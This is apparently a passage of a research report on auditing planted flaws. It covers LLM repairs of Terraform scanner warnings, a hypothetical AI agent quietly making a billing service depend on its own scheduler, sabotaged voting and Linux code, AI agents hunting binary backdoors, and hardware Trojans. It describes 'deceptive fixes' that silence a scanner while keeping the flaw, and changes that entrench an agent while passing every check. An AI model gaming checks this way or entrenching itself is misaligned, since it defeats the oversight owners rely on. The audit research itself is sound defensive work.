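The instructions explain at least part of the drop from 83.3% to 10.4%, because a model that follows an instruction to fix one problem will leave any other warnings in place. The figures for plans are low because the test environment often lacked other parts that a real module relies on, so Terraform could not plan the module. Only 14 of the 68 real modules reached plan comparison, compared with 23 of the 28 planted ones. When the researchers supplied some of the missing parts, 45 of the real modules reached it. Small modules built for a test are easier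 to audit than real ones, so an exercise that uses only small modules will overstate how much of a real system the audit can cover.

Human reviewers then checked whether the repairs that had reached plan comparison had actually removed the flaw. The primary model and GPT-4o each fixed all 23 planted modules and Claude fixed 22, but the results for the real modules were very different.

| Model | Flaw fixed | Warning gone, flaw still there | Warning still there |
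|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 of 14 | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 14 | 9 of 14 (64.3%) | 1 of 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 14 | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 1 of 14 |

The study calls the repairs in the middle column "deceptive fixes". In nine of the primary model's ten cases, the repair rearranged a permission policy. The policy no longer triggered the scanner but still granted access to every resource of the relevant type. In one of the nine, the model also limited the permitted actions to reading. In the tenth case, the repair left a placeholder password accessible.

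These percentages are much less general than they look. With 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the primary model runs from 45% to 88%. All nine permission cases came from a single Checkov rule, which is not among those the paper lists for the planted modules. When the extra parts made another 31 real modules comparable, the reviewers found no deceptive fixes among them, so the combined figure for real modules is 10 out of 45, or 22%. The study concludes that the problem is systemic because the three models did not differ significantly, but samples of 14 could easily miss a large difference. Its tables also disagree on how many repairs reached plan comparison, with one implying 41 for GPT-4o and 45 for Claude and another giving 37 for each.

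It is also not certain what the rule, CKV2_AWS_11, checks. The study describes it as a test for permissions that cover every resource. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* documents a rule numbered APPSEC2_AWS_11, which concerns missing records of network traffic. Palo Alto Networks maintains Checkov, so the two are probably the same rule under different names. If they are, the study either misnamed the rule or judged nine repairs against the wrong requirement.

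The basic finding is still plausible, because a 2024 study cited by Alsaid and colleagues found something similar. GPT-4 cleared 84.7% of Checkov's alarms, but about a fifth of the apparent successes either broke the file or did not fix the actual problem.

"Deceptive" describes only the outcome and implies no motive. The reviewers saw no evidence that a model had recognised the rule's limits and deliberately exploited them, but they could not have told without a record of its reasoning. The study offers three explanations: the training data may be full of superficial fixes, the rule may test the form of a policy instead of its effect, or the prompt may have failed to say what the rule was for. Adding the rule's purpose to the prompt would be an easy way to test the last explanation, but the researchers leave that for later work.

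The study describes an adversary who submits a false repair on purpose, but it doesn't test one. The models it tested had no reason to preserve the flaw and were not hiding anything from an auditor looking for it. An adversary might do better than these models at satisfying the scanner, or might be caught by a reviewer who compares permissions before and after the repair. The result does show that a clean scan after a repair is weak evidence that the flaw is gone. When a blue team reports that it has fixed a planted flaw, the referee should therefore check what the account or service can still do.

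A full scan before and after each repair would have given some warning. The study states that deceptive fixes pass all five checks, but nine of the primary model's ten triggered a new Checkov warning, so those nine cannot have passed the full scan. The researchers suggest flagging any repair that adds a warning, which would have caught those nine but also flagged 16 of the 54 genuine fixes, a false positive rate of 30%. They also wrote a filter that searches the plan for permissions covering every resource and catches all nine permission cases. They designed it around those cases and report no false positive rate, so it may do much worse on other flaws.

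### A dependency that complies with every rule

All of these studies had a bad setting to find, but an engineered dependency may not contain one. Suppose that in the earlier billing example, where an AI agent routes the nightly invoice run through its own scheduler, the company manages both services with Terraform. The agent proposes a change that deletes billing's own timer and adds a message queue through which the scheduler triggers billing, a permission to use the queue, and a network connection. The agent's stated reason is "run all nightly jobs from one place", and a manager approves the change.

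A scan with rules from Checkov's list gives this result.

| Part of the change | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Message queue | The queue must encrypt its data | Pass |
| Scheduler program | Its settings must not contain passwords or keys | Pass |
| Scheduler's permission | No policy may allow every action | Pass |
| Network connection | Every security group must have a description | Pass |
| Billing's own timer | None, because the timer no longer exists | No result |

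The scanner's passes are correct, because each setting is good practice and the scheduler has only the rights it needs. Billing depends on the scheduler only because the timer was deleted, and the scanner can't check a timer that no longer exists. A comparison with the declared state also finds no drift, because Terraform made exactly the change that the files describe.

Rules can cover connections between resources. For example, the Palo Alto Networks rule on traffic records checks a network and its log together. The company could write a similar rule requiring every essential service to keep its own way to start. That rule would catch this dependency, but only if somebody had already thought of the danger and listed billing as an essential service.

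Auditors can also check ownership records. Suppose the finance systems team owns billing and a different team runs the agent. The auditor can ask who approved the change for billing. If the manager who approved it was responsible only for the agent, the finance systems team never agreed to depend on the scheduler, even though it will have no invoices when the scheduler stops. The record has to name a person or team that can answer. In CISA's 2026 test, the government body could not name one for one of its own servers.

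A dependency map shows which services need which others. Auditors can build one partly from references between resources in the Terraform files and partly from records of the calls that services actually make. For example, last quarter's map might show billing starting by itself, while the new one shows that the invoice run can only be reached through the scheduler. The new map alone would show this link but not that billing used to start without the scheduler, so auditors should keep old maps.

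The stated reason is useful because the auditor can check it. Running all nightly jobs from one place is a sensible aim, but it does not require deleting the timer, which could have stayed as a backup. The auditor can ask whether anyone had complained about separate timers, whether the other nightly jobs also moved, and whether anyone proposed keeping the timer as a backup. If only billing moved, the stated reason does not fit the change.

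Each of these checks will also flag many harmless links, so it makes sense to combine them. Suppose a company's map has 600 links between services, of which 40 are new this quarter. Twelve of the 40 connect services with different owners, and in three of those the change also removed the older way of working. An auditor could look into those three changes in an afternoon. This filter would miss any dependency planted between two services with the same owner, and nobody has measured how many planted dependencies it would miss overall.

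If the auditor finds the billing link, they can report that billing has no other way to start, that its owners did not approve this, and that the stated reason did not require it. Someone would have to try a removal test to learn whether staff could start the invoice run by hand and how long they would need.

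## Flaws planted in source code for human reviewers

Researchers were scoring reviewers against a record of planted flaws long before anyone used AI systems to search compiled programs for them. The early exercises used source code, the text that programmers write. Two of them, Hack-a-Vote and the Pvote review, involved voting software, and the reviewers knew it contained flaws. In 2020, two researchers sent faulty changes to the Linux kernel without telling the reviewers. The researchers later withdrew their paper, and their university was banned from contributing to Linux.

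### Hack-a-Vote

After the disputed 2000 presidential election, many American election officials turned to voting machines that record votes only electronically. A dishonest programmer could change the result on such a machine, and there would be no paper ballots to check it against. Dan Wallach and his colleagues at Rice University wrote a small voting program, Hack-a-Vote, and built an exercise around it for a graduate course in computer security. They published the results in 2004.

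The students worked in teams of two. Each team first played developers bribed to rig an election and had two weeks to alter the program. It then had one week to audit the altered programs of two other teams, so two teams audited each program. The program had only about 2,000 lines, with clear comments, and the students already knew the original. A standard tool would have listed every changed line within seconds, but the rules forbade comparing the two versions directly, so the students had to work from memory.

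The planted flaws changed votes, bypassed the login, revealed how people had voted or stopped the machines from working. Both teams of auditors found about two-thirds of the flaws. They both missed one, and each of the rest was found by only one team. On average, a team therefore found a little under 83%, which is halfway between the share that both teams found and the share that at least one team found. A more exact figure would require the total number of planted flaws, which the published results don't include.

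The only planted flaw that all four auditors missed could cut a voting terminal off from the console that checked voters' PINs. The planted flaws closest to persistence were back doors, including one that gave an outsider an administrator password. Each was found by at least one team. A second team was clearly worth having, although it would also have added false alarms, which nobody counted. Every program contained a planted flaw, so there were no clean controls.

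Some teams noticed a change without understanding what it did. In one program, auditors saw that something was wrong but did not work out that a candidate could disappear from the final count and another candidate would receive the votes, possibly because the planted flaw was faulty. This counts as a detection, but an election official who received such a report would not know that the count was wrong.

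The students had less time than professional auditors would have had, because they had other courses to attend, but they also had much less code to review. The software of one commercial voting machine of the period, made by Diebold, had over 50,000 lines, about 25 times as many as the students reviewed. An employee of a company that had reviewed the Diebold software put the chance that malicious code in it would escape notice at 99.9%, but this was an opinion, not a measurement. Wallach was still running the exercise four years later. In *Hack-a-vote* (2008), an article on phys.org, he says that students "often, but not always" find the changes, and that real voting software is much larger and more complex.

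### Pvote

The computer scientist Ka-Ping Yee wrote another voting program, Pvote, to be as secure and as easy to check as possible. When experts reviewed it in 2007, Yee and his colleague David Wagner also tested the reviewers by planting a flaw in the finished program. Wagner later invited the public to look for the flaw. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) includes his description of the original review.

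The reviewers received far more help than most auditors get. Yee and Wagner told them that a particular 100-line region contained at least one bug. The reviewers also had the rest of the code, an explanation of the design and a document arguing in detail why the original program was secure. They could also question the people who had planted the bug.

Yee and Wagner chose a bug that would survive the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast a few ballots, normally at least one for each candidate, and check the count. Reading the code was therefore the main way to find it. Wagner's account omits the number of bugs, how difficult each was meant to be and which reviewers found them, so we can't calculate a detection rate from it.

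If experts find a bug after someone has narrowed the search to 100 lines, they show only that it can be found. Ordinary reviewers, who must read the whole program and have no reason to suspect it, might still miss the bug. But if the experts fail even with that help, an ordinary review would very probably fail too.

Yee warned the reviewers to treat him and his colleagues as adversaries who might lie, but to save time the team promised truthful answers to any factual question that the reviewers could in principle check for themselves, such as how the program behaved when it ran. An exercise with engineered dependencies could use the same rule. In the billing example, auditors could trust the red team's account of which service calls which, because records of the calls would expose a false answer, but not its account of why the agent had deleted billing's timer.

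### Three patches for the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices, has more than 28 million lines of code. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, by email. A maintainer, usually a volunteer, reads each patch to their part of the kernel and decides whether to accept it.

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether a malicious contributor could get a vulnerability past the Linux kernel's reviewers. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* defines a "hypocrite commit" as a small patch that fixes a minor fault and creates a serious one. Wu and Lu prepared three, each changing fewer than five lines. Each fixed a real fault but also made the kernel use memory after freeing it. Attackers can sometimes exploit this kind of error, though Wu and Lu note that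 their three vulnerabilities may not have been exploitable.

The patches went out in August 2020 under false identities, according to a timeline quoted in a mailing-list reply by Kees Cook (2021), a kernel developer. Wu and Lu (2020) write in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they planned to wait until a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, then immediately point out the hidden fault, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and send a correct one. They say they did this in all three cases and that no faulty patch entered any branch of Linux.

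By this account, the maintainers detected none of the three planted flaws. That would be weak evidence about how well they detect flaws in general, since three misses are compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 70% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Wu and Lu had also looked through 100 candidates of each of two types and picked three that seemed likely to get through.

A 2021 investigation by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group that includes kernel developers, casts doubt on the claim of three successes. According to Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota*, the board counted five patches, four of them faulty, and found that maintainers had rejected all four. If so, none of the planted flaws got through, although a maintainer can reject a patch without noticing its planted flaw. The University of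 Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) accepts the board's findings as comprehensive, apart from one missing email address.

The most striking detection figure in the paper has nothing to do with the three patches. Wu and Lu went through patches by other people from January 2015 to August 2020 that had introduced the same type of memory error, or would have if maintainers had accepted them. They defined the catch rate as

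catch rate = *C* / (*C* + *E*)

where *C* is the number of vulnerabilities that maintainers caught during review and *E* is the number that got through and came to light later. For the category of code that was hardest to review, the catch rate was about 19%.

Like the rates for cloud configuration audits, this figure may be too high because it leaves out flaws that nobody has found. If maintainers caught 19 flaws and 81 came to light later, the catch rate would be 19%, but another 20 undiscovered flaws would lower it to about 16%. The figure may also be too low, because a maintainer who asks for a correction without naming the danger may leave no record of a catch. As far as anyone knows, these flaws were honest mistakes, and an adversary who chooses where to put a flaw could be more likely to get it past maintainers.

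### The response

The objections began in November 2020, when Lu announced the paper on Twitter. On 1 December, Sarah Jamie Lewis and other researchers objected that the study had experimented on the developers. They sent their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted the paper. Wu and Lu replied that they had studied a process, not individuals. They had not asked their university's ethics board in advance, but the board later agreed that the work was not research on human subjects. Wu and Lu apologised for wasting maintainers' time.

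In April 2021 the kernel developers received more patches from the university. These were apparently sincere but poor, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, took them for another experiment. He banned the whole university from contributing and called for a review of all its earlier contributions. The review covered 435 changes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, and involved more than 80 developers, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the deliberately faulty code had reached the main kernel.

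The researchers apologised again on 24 April, accepting that it was hurtful to make the community a subject of research "without its knowledge or permission" (quoted in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*). They also withdrew the paper, as the IEEE S&P (2021) programme committee confirmed in a statement on 6 May. The conference then announced an ethics review board for the following year.

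Cleaning up after the small exercise took a lot of work. Kernel developers could not rely on the university's account of what it had sent, because the researchers had used false names and had not left a list with anyone the developers trusted. Even the advisory board's list was missing an address. If the researchers had given a referee a one-page list in August 2020, they might have spared the developers much of the work.

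### When auditors need not know

Many legitimate exercises are kept secret from the auditors. CISA's red teams work without most staff knowing, and companies send their own employees fake phishing emails. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) compared the UMN patches to such exercises and thought that critics were exaggerating the harm of a few bad patches. Another reader replied that someone senior authorises a phishing test, and that employees have usually agreed to rules that allow such monitoring. The kernel maintainers had not agreed to any such rules.

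There are serious arguments for keeping the individual reviewers uninformed, but they don't justify keeping the secret from everyone responsible for the project. An attacker would not ask permission, and maintainers who expect a faulty patch next week will read more carefully than usual. Wu and Lu also argued that users have a right to know about risks in software they depend on. The researchers could still have approached the advisory board or a few senior maintainers, who could have rejected the idea or stopped the patches.

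It is harder to say who can consent on behalf of volunteers. An employer can agree to the use of its employees' working time, but a senior maintainer has no such authority over another volunteer's free time. One solution is to ask volunteers to join a pool in advance, knowing that some patches over the next year will be tests but not when they will come. The Linux Foundation made a stricter request of the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*, asking that future ethics reviews normally ensure that the people in an experiment consent to it.

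In the discussion at LWN, one of the researchers who had complained to the conference said that academics may do without informed consent only if asking for it would defeat a study of overriding public interest and an independent committee closely supervises the work. The Minnesota study would not have met the supervision requirement, since its researchers asked their ethics board only afterwards. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, still use it as an example of a controversial incident when they discuss ethics at security conferences.

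Planting flaws without the auditors' knowledge is defensible if the system's owner and someone entitled to speak for the auditors have agreed to it, and if warning the auditors would spoil the measurement. If the system is live, the exercise also needs safeguards.

- An independent body reviews the plan before the first plant goes in.
- The record of plants, which the referee holds, also lists every name, account and address that the red team uses.
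- A technical block keeps each plant away from real users, even if the red team is asleep or its email fails.
- The referee sets a limit on how many plants there are and how much of the auditors' time they may take.
- Afterwards someone outside the red team checks that every plant is gone, and the auditors learn what happened.

The third safeguard was the weakest point of the Minnesota procedure. Wu and Lu relied on having time to step in after a maintainer approved a patch and before it entered the kernel. If a maintainer had applied a patch without replying first, Wu and Lu would have had no signal to step in.

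Blocking the planted code before release works well when the exercise tests reviewers who approve changes. It doesn't work for an audit of a running system, because the code has to be in place for auditors to find it. For that kind of audit, the red team needs a copy of the system or a service whose failure would harm nobody. This is especially important when the planted code creates an engineered dependency. In the billing example, an auditor who didn't know about the exercise might switch off the scheduler and stop real invoices.

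### What a warning does to the detection rate

The three exercises gave their reviewers very different information.

| Exercise | What reviewers knew | What they had to check | Could they see which lines were new? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-a-Vote | Every program contained a plant | 2,000 lines | No | The average team found about 80% |
| Pvote | There was at least one bug in a marked region | 100 lines, with the rest as context | No | No detection rate in Wagner's account |
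| Linux kernel | Nothing | Patches of fewer than five lines, in a program of 28 million | Yes | Accounts conflict: all three plants passed, or maintainers rejected all four |

The difference between Hack-a-Vote's 80% and the 19% catch rate for Linux does not measure the effect of a warning, because the kernel is thousands of times larger, the flaws were of another kind, and the 19% covers only the most difficult code. The table does show that a list of changes is not enough by itself. The maintainers, unlike the students, saw exactly which lines were new, but they still had to work out how those lines would interact with code elsewhere. An auditor who compares a configuration with its baseline also sees what changed but still has to work out how the changes interact with the rest of the system.

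Reviewers who know that a flaw has been planted keep searching until they find something, while those who don't know may stop once a change seems to do what its author says. The detection rate of warned reviewers therefore mostly measures skill, while the rate of unwarned reviewers also depends on attention. As a rough model, the unwarned rate is *a* × *s*, where *a* is the share of planted flaws that reviewers examine closely and *s* is the share of those that they find. If warned reviewers examine everything closely and find 80% of the flaws, and equally skilled unwarned reviewers examine only a quarter of the flaws closely, the unwarned rate is 20%.

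An organisation that knows only the 20% unwarned rate can't tell what to improve. Better training might raise *s* from 80% to 90%, but that would lift the unwarned rate only to 22.5%. If auditors looked closely at half the plants instead of a quarter, the rate would double to 40%. To separate the two effects, the referee can give the same systems to two randomly chosen groups of auditors and warn only one group, which none of the three exercises did.

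The second review of the university's patches comes closest to testing whether suspicion helps reviewers find flaws, though by accident. Maintainers had accepted those patches when they had no particular reason for suspicion. In 2021 other developers reread them, now suspecting sabotage, and found mistakes that the first reviewers had let through. According to one participant in the discussion at LWN, Kroah-Hartman prepared to undo the patches, dropped the reversal wherever a reviewer found the original sound, and kept it where the original was faulty. However, the suspicious reviewers also had more time and hindsight, and the mistakes they caught were probably honest ones.

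Suspicion also led Kroah-Hartman to treat sincere patches as hostile, and many sound patches had to go through review a second time. Warning auditors can raise their false positive rate along with their sensitivity, which makes clean controls even more important. Exercise designers should tell auditors only that some of the systems may contain a plant.

Auditors rarely get a warning outside an exercise, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. A detection rate from warned auditors is best read as what they can do when looking hard, and the referee should publish the exact wording of the warning beside it.

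## Alterations hidden in compiled programs and in chips

The students who audited Hack-a-Vote could read commented source code and already knew the original program. A company that buys software usually has neither advantage. It receives a compiled program, or binary, made of the machine instructions that a processor runs. A company that orders chips, by contrast, knows exactly what it asked the factory to make but can't easily see what the factory made.

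Researchers have tested searches of both compiled programs and chips by planting alterations and keeping a record of them. In BinaryAudit, AI agents look for backdoors (hidden ways to control a program) in compiled server software, without a trusted original for comparison. In a 2023 study of four chips, the blue team, which searched for the alterations, had the design files for comparison.

### Server programs without an original

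Compiling source code into machine instructions removes most names and much of the structure. Reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its source code, use decompilers to turn the instructions into more readable code, but the output is full of meaningless labels.

*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński et al., 2026) describes BinaryAudit, which tests whether AI agents can find backdoors in compiled programs. The team inserted backdoors by hand into four open-source server programs and compiled the results. Each agent gets a compiled program and free reverse-engineering tools, including Ghidra, a decompiler from the US National Security Agency. In most detection tasks, the agent has to give the address of the function that contains the backdoor, so it scores nothing for only suspecting that there is one. Other tasks use clean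 programs as controls.

When the benchmark appeared in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 49% of the detection tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 37%. In 28% of tests on clean programs, the models reported a backdoor or another problem that did not exist. Grabowski and colleagues call the planted backdoors unsophisticated and think a skilled reverse engineer could spot them fairly easily, so a careful adversary would probably evade these agents more often.

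Quesma, the company that runs the benchmark, has published all the tasks. This lets anyone repeat the test, but developers can also train new models on the tasks.

The top score has not risen since the launch. The benchmark's leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, lists 26 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro ties Opus 4.6 at 49% and wrongly flags clean programs in 17% of runs. GPT-5.2 Codex finds 46% and raises no false alarms at its highest effort setting, but scores only 9% at its standard setting. The newer GPT-5.4 reaches only 18% at its highest setting. The newest models listed date from March 2026, so current models may do considerably better.

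The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but it rests on only 24 runs on eight clean programs. Even if the runs were independent, the result would be compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 14%. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool needs a rate below 0.001%, since most software is safe, and confirming a rate that low would take hundreds of thousands of clean programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a measured false positive rate of 17%. If one program in a hundred contained a plant, about 3% of its flags would be correct.

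The average score also hides large differences between tasks. Quesma's *gemini-3.1-pro-preview* gives that model's results from three runs of each task. The results below are grouped by what the agent had to do.

| Task for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Locate the backdoor in dnsmasq, which gives devices their network addresses | 21 of 24 |
| Locate the backdoor in Dropbear (remote logins) or lighttpd (web pages) | 0 of 15 |
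| Say which of several copies of lighttpd or Sozu (which distributes web traffic) contain a backdoor | 7 of 18 |
| Recognise that a program is clean | 20 of 24 |

The model's 49% depends heavily on one program, dnsmasq. In the other programs it never located a backdoor, and it succeeded only in tasks where it could pick the right copy without saying where the backdoor was. Nine of its failures were on Dropbear, where the backdoors, judging by the task names, break the login check, which is the closest these tests come to persistence. A run cost about 70 cents, so an organisation could afford to repeat each audit many times, but repetition would hardly help with a backdoor that the model missed every time.

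The programs were also easier to read than many others because the free decompilers handle C programs well. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load a 50-megabyte web server written in Go, a newer language, and then returned incorrect data, so the researchers left Go programs out.

### A backdoor that looked like routine administration

Claude Opus 4.5 found one of the lighttpd backdoors in five minutes. It searched the program for suspicious text and found none. It then listed the operating system functions that each part used, which showed that one part could run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). It traced this ability to a single function and decompiled it. The function ran any command that a visitor put in a certain line of a web request. Finally, the model checked that the server really used the function. The compiled file had kept the function's name, which mentioned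 a "debug header", and the model treated this as a warning sign. An adversary could choose a less revealing name.

Opus 4.6 failed to identify a backdoor that the testers considered embarrassingly obvious. They had added seven lines to dnsmasq that made it run commands sent by any device on the network. The model found early on that the program could run shell commands, traced this to the right function and read the code. It then concluded that the function was probably legitimate, because dnsmasq normally runs scripts when it assigns an address. It never checked where the command came from. The server's owner chooses the scripts that dnsmasq normally runs, whereas the backdoor took its command from a network message.

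The model's assumption was reasonable, because most code that resembles routine administration is routine administration. An auditor who refused to assume so would flag every script that dnsmasq runs. But the model relied on what this kind of function usually does without checking who controls this one. An auditor could also miss a second administrator account, because every company has such accounts, or the billing link, because schedulers normally start jobs. To catch these plants, an auditor has to check who can use the account, or whether billing can still start by itself.

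BinaryAudit counts this run as a miss, although the model examined the right function before dismissing it. If agents had to list every function they dismissed and explain why, a human reader might have caught the error. But the list could take a long time to read, because these programs often have hundreds or thousands of functions.

Another version of the dnsmasq plant prints a message that makes it look like a normal address script. Quesma gives results for 23 models on this version, of which four found the plant in every run and eight never did. The message did not affect the models consistently. According to Quesma's *gpt-5.2-codex-xhigh*, GPT-5.2 Codex at its highest setting always found the plain version but found the one with the message in only one run of three. According to Quesma's *claude-opus-4.6*, Opus 4.6 always found the one with the message but not the plain one. Some of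 these differences may be due to chance, since there were only three runs of each version.

Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite error and reported a backdoor that did not exist. It claimed that an option for setting a time limit would run any command typed after it. The source code treats the value as a number and never runs it, and several other details in the report were not in the program. The researchers could check the claim quickly because they had the source code. A customer who has only the compiled program would have to pay someone to reverse-engineer it.

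### Chips compared with their design files

Most companies that design chips send the design to a specialised factory. Someone at the factory, or someone who intercepts the file, could alter the design before production. Engineers call such a malicious change a hardware Trojan. Software updates can't remove it from a finished chip, so the owner has to replace the chip.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested how well a blue team could find hidden alterations in four real chips. The chips came from successive manufacturing generations, which engineers label in nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean newer generations with finer structures. A chip's logic consists mostly of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple operation. Designers fill the gaps between them with filler cells that do nothing.

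The red team could not alter existing chips, so Thorben Moos, who had designed them, altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The blue team then compared the chips with the files without knowing what he had changed or where. Each file had ten changes at random positions. Four made it look as if the factory had replaced filler with a working cell, and six as if it had replaced one working cell with another. In total, he changed 40 of 3.4 million cells.

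The blue team milled and etched away the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, then photographed it with an electron microscope. Software joined the thousands of images, lined them up with the design file and cut out a picture of every cell. To find added cells, it looked for vias (metal contacts that show up as bright dots) where the file had only filler. To find replaced cells, it picked one cell of each type as a reference and compared the others with the same label to it.

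| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Unaltered cells flagged | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Approximate hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes (92.5%) and missed three replaced cells on the newest chip. It also flagged 517 unaltered cells, many of them because dust or debris covered part of the picture. The false positive rate was only about 0.015%, but the changes were so rare that just 7% of the 554 flags were correct. The false alarms matter less here than they would in BinaryAudit, since a person can look through 554 small pictures fairly quickly.

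The method destroys each chip it examines, so a company can inspect only a sample. The result applies to the remaining chips only if the factory made them all the same way.

### Cells that look alike

The red team had picked its replacement cells at random, but a real adversary would choose more carefully. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, returned to the same images to find out whether poor image quality or the cells themselves had caused the three misses. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 images into one pattern of vias, which removed most of the noise. They then compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions.

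Some cells could not be told apart, however clean the pattern was. The 28 nm chip had five pairs with identical patterns, the 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one each, and the closest pair on the 65 nm chip was 97% alike. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs the exact opposite of the other. Better pictures of the same kind would not distinguish the cells in the identical pairs. More expensive imaging that reveals the chemical treatment of the silicon might, but Dorschel and colleagues did not test it.

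They also tried their via patterns on the 24 replaced cells from the first study.

| Chip | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found all 24, but the test was not blind. The data had been public for years, and three of the researchers, including Moos, had worked on the first study. Dorschel and colleagues write that their method reduces false alarms on three of the four chips, but their figures show a reduction on only two. On the 65 nm chip, bright flaws in the images look like vias, and false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000.

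A perfect score on random replacements also doesn't show that the method can detect swaps between cells that look identical. When the researchers tested such swaps, their method missed a large share of them and, for some pairs, did little better than guessing. They also showed that in two complete designs for a small processor, replacing two or three cells with their look-alikes gave every program the highest level of privilege. They never had these designs manufactured, and they expect the change would become obvious as soon as an ordinary program tried something the processor should forbid.

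A designer can defend against this swap by avoiding the nine types of cell that make up the five identical pairs in the 28 nm library. The factory could still insert one of those cells, but the design would no longer contain its double, so the swap would be detectable. Leaving these types out increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. The designer has to do this before production, so they need to plan for the audit while designing the chip.

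Designers can also try to make a chip layout hard to tamper with. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest on 7 nm designs in which 23 designers in four blue teams tried to secure their layouts against a red team of three. Even the best layouts had some weaknesses the red team could exploit, so inspection after production would still be necessary.

### Finding a difference or judging a purpose

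The blue team in the chip study could detect a replaced cell without knowing what it was for, because the file showed a different cell in that place. Only this mismatch revealed the change, since the replacement was an ordinary cell from the same library. The agents in BinaryAudit had nothing to compare with, so they had to work out what each suspicious function did and whether a server of that type should do it. This is much harder, especially when the planted code resembles normal administration.

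The dnsmasq backdoor would be much harder to miss with an original for comparison. If the auditor also had a clean copy, compiled from the same version with the same tools and settings, the seven added lines would show up as a difference, however normal they looked. The auditor would still have to explain the difference, but could no longer ignore it just because dnsmasq often runs scripts.

The original may not account for the whole gap between 92.5% and 49%, because the two exercises also differ in the objects audited, the alterations planted and the search methods. Their false positive rates are not comparable either, because the chip study counts cells and BinaryAudit counts whole programs. Each of the four chips had at least six false flags, so an auditor who rejected any chip with a flag would have rejected all four, and probably a clean chip too. The original helps by making each flag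 easy to settle. A person who sees a speck of dust in the picture can dismiss the flag without understanding the chip.

Some BinaryAudit tasks give the agent three copies of a program, without saying which are clean, and ask it to identify the ones that contain a backdoor. The researchers expected this to be easier than locating a backdoor in a single program, but it wasn't. In Quesma's results for one such task, on the Sozu load balancer, only Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run, while most other models failed every time. Comparing two copies can show that they differ, but the auditor still has to judge which one is clean.

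The comparison becomes harder when the copies are supposed to differ. In Quesma's *Sozu Multi-Architecture Backdoor Detection*, the copies are compiled for different types of processor, so their machine code differs almost everywhere for harmless reasons. No listed model succeeded in more than two of three runs. Two of the models that succeeded twice, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Haiku 4.5, had never solved the simpler version, which suggests that some of the successes were guesses.

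### When a working system has an original

Comparison works unusually well for chips because nothing about a chip should change after the designer sends off the file, so any real difference is a fault or an attack. Comparison works nearly as well for software released in fixed versions. The publisher can post a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, and a customer whose copy gives a different hash knows that the file has changed. If the hash comes from somewhere the attackers don't control, this check can expose attacks like the recent one on the text editor Notepad++, in which state-sponsored hackers replaced the genuine program files with infected ones.

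A company that has the source code can compile the program again on a separate machine and compare the result with the copy it already has. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same file. Otherwise harmless differences, such as the date of the build, will hide the important ones. A customer of closed software can confirm that its copy matches the publisher's, but that doesn't help if the publisher, or someone inside the publisher's network, inserted the backdoor before release.

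Many of the things that entrench an actor, such as accounts, permissions and links between services, have no fixed version because they change every week for good reasons. A comparison with a trusted record from last quarter will reveal a new administrator account or a changed billing link, but also every legitimate change since then, and the auditor must judge the purpose of each change. Comparing running settings with declared ones has the same limit. Frequent records help because fewer legitimate changes accumulate between them.

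Sometimes a clean original never existed. If an AI agent set up both the billing service and the scheduler from the start, there is no earlier version in which billing starts without the scheduler. Auditors can then only compare the system with what its owners asked for, if anyone wrote that down.

### When the adversary can alter the original

Both chip studies assume that the design file is clean when it leaves the designer. Dorschel and colleagues explicitly exclude dishonest employees, tampered design software and malicious components from other suppliers. Any of these could put the same alteration into both the file and the chip. The two would then match, so the blue team would find nothing, however good its pictures were.

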